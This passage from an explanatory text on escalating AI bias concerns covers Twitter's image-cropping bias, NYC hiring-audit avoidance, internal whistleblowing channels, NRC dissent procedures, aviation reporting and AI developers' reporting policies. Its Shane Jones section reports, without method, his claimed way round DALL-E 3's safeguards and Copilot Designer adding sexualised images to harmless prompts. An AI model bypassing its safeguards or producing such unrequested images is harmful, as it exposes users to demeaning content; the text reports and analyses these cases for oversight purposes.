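The margin of error of one percentage point in the later results covers the random choice of pairs but not the choice of photographs, and one of the four groups had only 213 photographs. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo alone instead of side by side, the preference for white men became a preference for Black men. They suspected that light skin stood out against the dark backgrounds common in their photos. An outside user's test of 92 pairs on a white background had favoured Black faces. A written decision should therefore include how the team ran the test, or the next team may get the opposite result and not know why.

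Twitter based its decision on more than these numbers. Yee and colleagues argued that a perfectly even split would still leave users with no say in how a picture presented them. A crop centred on a woman's body could demean her even if the model had only picked out the number on her sports shirt. They found that about three in 100 photos of each sex were cropped away from the head, mostly because of such numbers or badges. Twitter concluded that cropping was "a decision best made by people".

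Twitter began testing uncropped previews in March 2021 and introduced them for all users of its phone apps in May. KRDO's *Twitter says its image-cropping algorithm was biased, so it’s ditching it* reported that the website was still using the model that month, but that Twitter planned to remove it. Twitter had made a promise about two weeks after the complaints, but the main fix took eight months. A default response might have shortened the wait. The software already used a plain centre crop when the two halves of a picture scored about the same, so Twitter could presumably have used it for every photo in the meantime, though some pictures would have been badly cropped.

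Rejected job applicants can't test a hiring model in minutes, as Twitter's users could with its image crops, so the hiring company needs an escalation trigger that doesn't depend on complaints.

### Getting round the rule

A team can avoid triggering escalation by not measuring bias. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The law lets employers judge whether their tools are covered, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation, but this discretion makes the duty to measure easy to avoid. A company can make avoidance harder by treating a missing figure like a bad one. If nobody has calculated the ratio for two months, the head of product gets the same message as if it had fallen below 0.80.

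Teams may also tune the model until it just passes. To reach 0.80, the hiring company could shortlist 80 more women, though women would still need 160 more places to match the men's rate. It could also shortlist 250 fewer men, which would lower the men's rate to 17.5% and raise the ratio to 0.80 without adding any women. A reader who sees only the ratio can't tell which change was made, so the report should give the counts before and after any change. American law also forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for men and women in employment tests, which rules out the crudest kind of tuning.

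Frequent alarms are the hardest problem, because ignoring them is often sensible. In a 2014 study of 77 intensive-care beds, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded more than 2.5 million monitor alarms in a month, including silent ones. A nurse who responded to every one would have had little time left for patients. The researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and found that 89% were false.

The hiring company's three needless checks a quarter are far below that, but the number would grow with every new model and group. The company could count how many checks led to a change and review the rule once a year. If only one check in 20 led to a change, the company could raise the minimum group size for the first level, though it would then take longer to notice a real gap in a small group.

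## Channels for reporting and disagreement

The hiring company's trigger sends the women's ratio of 0.70 to the head of product. That doesn't help an engineer whose company has no such trigger, or whose head of product wants the model left alone. Such an engineer needs a way to report the problem without going through a manager. If the company has approved one in advance, using it looks less disloyal, so the engineer risks less by speaking up.

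### Seven ways round a manager

Companies differ, but these are typical arrangements:

| Route | Who sees the report | Who must answer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager | That manager and anyone they consult | Nobody, unless company policy says so | The report goes back down to the manager who blocked it |
| Responsible-AI team | The team's reviewers | Often nobody | The team can't pause the model and doesn't tell the people who can |
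| Ombudsman | The ombudsman, in confidence | Nobody | The company never officially learns of the problem |
| Anonymous line | Often an outside vendor, then compliance staff or lawyers | Compliance staff | They don't understand the ratio and can't easily ask about it |
| Formal dissent procedure | Reviewers and a senior decision-maker | The decision-maker, in writing | It takes months, and colleagues learn who objected |
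| Board contact | A director or a board committee | The committee, if its rules say so | Directors ask management, which defends the model |
| Regulator | The agency's staff | The agency, though it may owe the engineer no explanation | The problem lies outside its powers |

A senior manager with authority over the model is usually the best first choice, because that person can pause it the same day. An ombudsman is a neutral adviser whom staff can consult privately about which other route to take. Most company ombudsmen don't investigate or decide anything, so an engineer who consults only the ombudsman hasn't escalated the problem.

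An anonymous hotline does little to hide the identity of an engineer whose name is already on the log entry. A teammate who has read the entry could make the report instead, and the company would not know which of the log's readers it came from. The accounting professor Kyle Welch says in Security Magazine that second-hand reports of this kind are more credible than people used to think.

Any of the internal reporting routes can lead back to someone with a stake in the outcome. Pari Center's *About That Confidential Employee Hotline* lists ways this happens, such as a chief executive ordering the compliance officer to end an investigation, or a board member passing the matter to the company's top lawyer without realising that the lawyer has a conflict of interest. A company can reduce the risk by deciding beforehand who takes over when a report concerns the person who would normally handle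 it.

### Two studies of company hotlines

The EU's whistleblower directive requires organisations with 50 or more staff to set up a reporting channel, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. It is harder to establish whether these channels do any good.

The largest study, Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies whose employees used the reporting system more faced fewer material lawsuits and paid less to settle them, according to an interview with Welch in JD Supra. U4 adds that they also faced fewer and smaller government fines. Stubben and Welch's earlier summary, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), compares such a company to a family whose teenager brings problems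 to the dinner table, and argues that more reports needn't mean more wrongdoing. Similarly, the open team's longer log didn't mean its models were worse.

The study compared companies where staff used the reporting system a lot with companies where they used it little. The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines, so the companies already had one, and the study can't show what happens when a company adds one.

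Good management alone could explain why companies with more internal reports face fewer lawsuits. Suppose well-run companies receive 20 reports a year per 1,000 employees and face one lawsuit each, while badly run ones receive five reports and face three lawsuits. The companies with four times as many reports would have a third as many lawsuits, even if the hotline prevented none. A better test would be for a company with 40 offices to introduce a hotline in 20 of them, chosen at random, and compare lawsuits between the two groups.

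Lawsuits are also a poor measure of how well internal reporting works for bias. Rejected applicants rarely find out how a model treated other people, so a company could ignore every internal report about its hiring model and still face no lawsuit.

For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Harvard business professor Eugene Soltes tested company hotlines by making four inquiries about alleged misconduct to each of nearly 250 companies. About a fifth of the companies had an obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that bounced, according to ProMarket. An engineer who met such an obstacle might reasonably conclude that the company didn't want to hear about problems.

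Soltes measured whether people could submit a report and whether anyone responded. A working hotline may still produce only a polite reply and no change to the model, so his results don't show that companies with working hotlines behave better than those without. His method does give companies an inexpensive way to test their own hotlines. Every quarter, a compliance department could have someone submit an invented report about a biased model, then check how long the report took to reach a person who understood it.

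Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a channel more easily. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) tested a reporting system in a setting where punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, which it describes as usual in practice. It warns that such a system may backfire and can create a false impression of compliance. A laboratory game differs greatly from work at a software company, but the result suggests that a new hotline could do harm.

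### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Between December 2023 and March 2024, the Microsoft engineer Shane Jones tried most of the routes in the table to raise concerns about DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, and Copilot Designer, the Microsoft product built on it. According to OODA Loop, he was testing both tools on his own initiative, and his job did not involve Copilot. The dates below come from GeekWire and from Jones's letter to Microsoft's board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024).

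| Date | What Jones did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | Told his leadership team about a way round DALL-E 3's safeguards, then filed it in Microsoft's security incident system | Security staff closed the case that day and suggested OpenAI's website |
| 9 December | Sent the details through OpenAI's website | By his account, no reply |
| 14 December | Posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3 | His manager said Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete it, and he did |
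| 30 January 2024 | Wrote to two senators, a congressman and Washington State's attorney general | Microsoft and OpenAI disputed his finding. He later met Senate staff |
| 14 February | Called for Copilot Designer's temporary removal in a post on an internal forum | The post got more than 70,000 views, and the product stayed up |
| 6 March | Wrote to a committee of Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law | The FTC confirmed that it had the letter but said nothing more |

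Jones also reported several problems to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI through its email address for reports. He wrote in his letter that the address forwarded messages to five employees, that he received no tracking number, and that he knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the people running it.

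The first channel failed because the security team monitored threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts, and a flaw in an image generator wasn't one. The team's reply ended, "I am proceeding with case closure." If the rules had required the team to find the right recipient before closing a case, the report might have reached the product's managers that week.

Jones made two separate claims. The first was that he had found a way past the safeguards. Microsoft investigated and said his technique did not bypass the filters in any of its image products, and OpenAI said much the same. The second was that Copilot Designer produced harmful images that users hadn't asked for. He said it sometimes added a woman in underwear when given the prompt "car accident". The companies' denials don't cover this second claim, and OpenAI had acknowledged in October 2023 that harmless prompts could produce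 suggestive images, particularly of women.

That second claim concerns bias, although this bias is harder to express as a ratio than the hiring model's. Jones sent the board a link to more than 200 examples, which show that the problem existed but not how often it occurred. He could have made the case harder to dismiss by generating 500 pictures from the same prompt and reporting how many sexualised a woman and how many a man.

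Microsoft said in March that it appreciated Jones's testing and had recommended its own "robust internal reporting channels" (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). Jones had used those channels from the first day. Microsoft had said in January that a senior product leader passed his report to OpenAI, so somebody may have been working on it. But Jones said that Microsoft still hadn't contacted him to discuss his concerns. An employee who hears nothing can't tell whether the company is investigating the report or ignoring it.

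He had also suggested smaller steps to Microsoft than withdrawing the product, such as warning users and changing its Android rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". After he went public, Copilot Designer appeared to be filtering its pictures heavily, according to a press report reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project. The timing suggests that publicity led to the filtering after three months of reports hadn't, though Microsoft may have been preparing the filters anyway.

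Microsoft has since described its arrangements in general terms. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* mentions an incident response programme for AI systems that fall short or that people misuse. Its answers to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, an international questionnaire, list customer feedback, outside research and deliberate attempts to break its systems among the ways it finds risks. The list doesn't include reports from Microsoft's own staff, although the incident programme may accept them.

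### Formal disagreement at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has a procedure for employees who think it has got something wrong. It calls such an objection a differing professional opinion. The NRC (2023) set out the steps in a directive:

1. Talk first. The employee normally raises the matter with supervisors. These talks have no time limit, and nobody has to keep a record of them.
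2. Submit a form. It states the agency's position, the employee's objection, and what could happen if the agency doesn't change its mind. An employee who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to submit it on their behalf. The procedure excludes fully anonymous objections.
3. Screening. A programme manager decides within ten business days whether the objection qualifies, and may spend another ten trying to settle it informally.
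4. Panel. Three people usually review the objection, one of them from a list that the employee may supply. The chair can't be the employee's supervisor, and the panel should avoid anyone who helped to form the disputed position. It agrees a summary of the issues with the employee and isn't supposed to consider the employee's motives.
5. Decision. A senior official, usually the head of the office responsible for the disputed document, reads the panel's report and writes to the employee with a decision and reasons. The official can reject the panel's advice.
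6. Appeal. An employee has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's top executive or, for some offices, to the commissioners.
7. Follow-up. If the decision calls for changes, an official sets dates for them and keeps the employee informed.

Employees do all this in working hours. Contractors can file an objection too, but they can't appeal.

The directive allowed 135 business days from submission of the form to a decision, including 75 for the panel's work. At the invented hiring company, which receives a new batch of applications each quarter, women would lose about 500 more places in that time. The NRC often took longer than the directive allowed. Mike King, its executive director for operations, told Nuclear News in *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) that the agency had been "pretty slow" and that many of the issues were "not all that safety significant".

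In March 2026 the NRC cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days. It now ranks each objection by its importance to safety, and reviewers put aside their other work until they finish. Participants at a 2025 workshop of former NRC leaders and staff had also favoured ranking objections this way, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025). At 21 days, the women in the example would lose about 80 places instead of 500. King said two pilots had averaged 7.5 days, but both tested a related, already faster procedure for objections to draft documents. The new target for established positions has not yet been proven, and a panel with fewer than 21 business days may miss things that a panel with 75 would have found.

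### What NRC staff think of the procedure

Staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, in an agency that makes thousands of decisions. That could mean that informal talks settle nearly all disagreements, or that people are afraid to object.

The NRC surveyed its staff at the end of 2015, and 70% responded (NRC Office of the Inspector General, *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey*, 2016). *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) highlights some of the answers. Only 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of somebody in the past year who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view. However, 77% said it was safe to speak up at the agency.

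Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group that has long criticised the NRC. The agency's own, more cautious study of reprisals, released in its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), found that the perception of reprisal might stop people from raising concerns, but that the data did not conclusively show reprisal to be widespread.

Answers about the differing-opinion procedure itself were worse. According to Lochbaum's *Chillin' at the NRC* (2015), nearly a fifth of staff expected negative repercussions from using it, and most were unsure that it worked. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that only 15% of the workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern through it. Some of the rest may have preferred to talk to a supervisor, as the agency recommends.

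People who have filed an objection can best judge the consequences of doing so, but there are too few of them to survey reliably. In 2016, 100% of those who answered reported negative consequences. Lochbaum notes that this could have been one person, but he also says that more than one filer told him privately of such consequences.

These figures are about a decade old and come from an agency that had a written procedure, an appeal process and a stated ban on reprisals. If a software company copied the form and the panel, many of its engineers would probably still be nervous about using them.

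### Reporting mistakes in aviation

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system carried the warning to other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million of them. It works like this:

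1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member describes an incident or a hazard to NASA. A detachable strip on the form carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Specialists read the report and may phone the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the strip, stamped with the date, and removes details from the report that would identify the person.
4. If the hazard looks serious, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can deal with it. Many reports also go into a public database.

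The returned strip can protect a pilot who broke a rule. If the breach was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days, the FAA can still find that a violation occurred but won't impose a fine or suspend the licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and a pilot loses it if the FAA has found another violation in the previous five years. It also applies only to FAA penalties, so an airline could still discipline its own pilot.

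NASA can't order anyone to fix anything. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can't show how common a hazard is. The reporting system is most useful for spotting a problem that several people have each seen once.

### What an AI company could copy

The NRC's procedure suits a dispute about one model. Its most useful features are a reviewer the objector helps choose and a written answer with reasons. A company with 30 employees might not have three people for the panel who understand the model and didn't help build it, but it could pay an outside statistician to fill that role.

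A company using the NRC's procedure would need to change the rule that staff can object only to positions the agency has adopted in a signed and dated document. Many companies deploy a model without anybody signing a statement that its results are fair, so under that rule an engineer would have nothing to object to. The company could instead let staff challenge any deployed model. It would also need an interim measure, such as holding back rejection letters, because the model keeps running during the review.

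The aviation system suits software that many employers share. Suppose three customers of the hiring vendor each have results for 120 women over 50. None has enough data to rule out chance, but their combined results cover 360 women, more than the 257 needed to be likely to detect the gap. An independent body that received all three reports could tell the vendor and every other customer about the gap, though it would have trouble hiding who had reported.

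Limited immunity could help engineers who are partly to blame. An engineer who chose managers' old ratings as the training labels, and later realises that the managers had underrated women, has a reason to keep quiet whoever the boss is, because the choice of labels was their own. The company could promise not to discipline anyone who reports an honest mistake within ten days of noticing it. As in aviation, the deadline would reward engineers for reporting while they were still unsure. The promise shouldn't cover anyone who hid the result, or engineers could escape discipline by confessing late.

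### What AI companies promise

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, includes a control under which an organisation must define a process for people to report concerns about its role in an AI system at any stage of the system's life. The accompanying guidance recommends confidentiality or anonymity, qualified staff with powers to investigate, protection from reprisals and a response within a suitable time. The wording is broad enough to cover bias. But the standard sets no deadline for a response, and an organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. Certification therefore means that an auditor has checked the company's management system, but it doesn't guarantee that an engineer's report will get an answer.

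Leading AI developers' reporting policies vary in scope. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, covers suspected breaches of law and company policy and offers an anonymous hotline, so an engineer could use it to report bias that looks unlawful. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of that policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it, or to the board if the report concerned that executive. That policy is about catastrophic risks, so an engineer would need another channel to report a gap in shortlisting rates.

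Outsiders have had few whistleblowing policies to assess. When the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety, graded seven companies in July 2025, it found that only OpenAI had published its full policy. Engineers can compare published policies before they take a job, but a policy doesn't show whether anyone answers the hotline. Soltes's method could show this if employees agreed to submit test reports.

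California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update each reporter monthly on the investigation and any action taken, and share the reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. Monthly updates would have addressed one of Jones's main complaints. But the requirement covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 itself, so a company can comply even if nobody reads its reports of bias.

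Under one of the four commitments in the White House accord of September 2026, according to Koch and his co-writers, companies will work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. This doesn't by itself give staff a way to report anything, so its value to engineers would depend largely on whether they could take a finding straight to the auditor. Koch and his co-writers argue that, under voluntary arrangements, a company shares only what it wants to, and an auditor who hears only from management will have the same view of a biased model as the board does. The accord is with major AI developers, so an engineer at a small hiring vendor would depend on whatever channel the vendor had set up.
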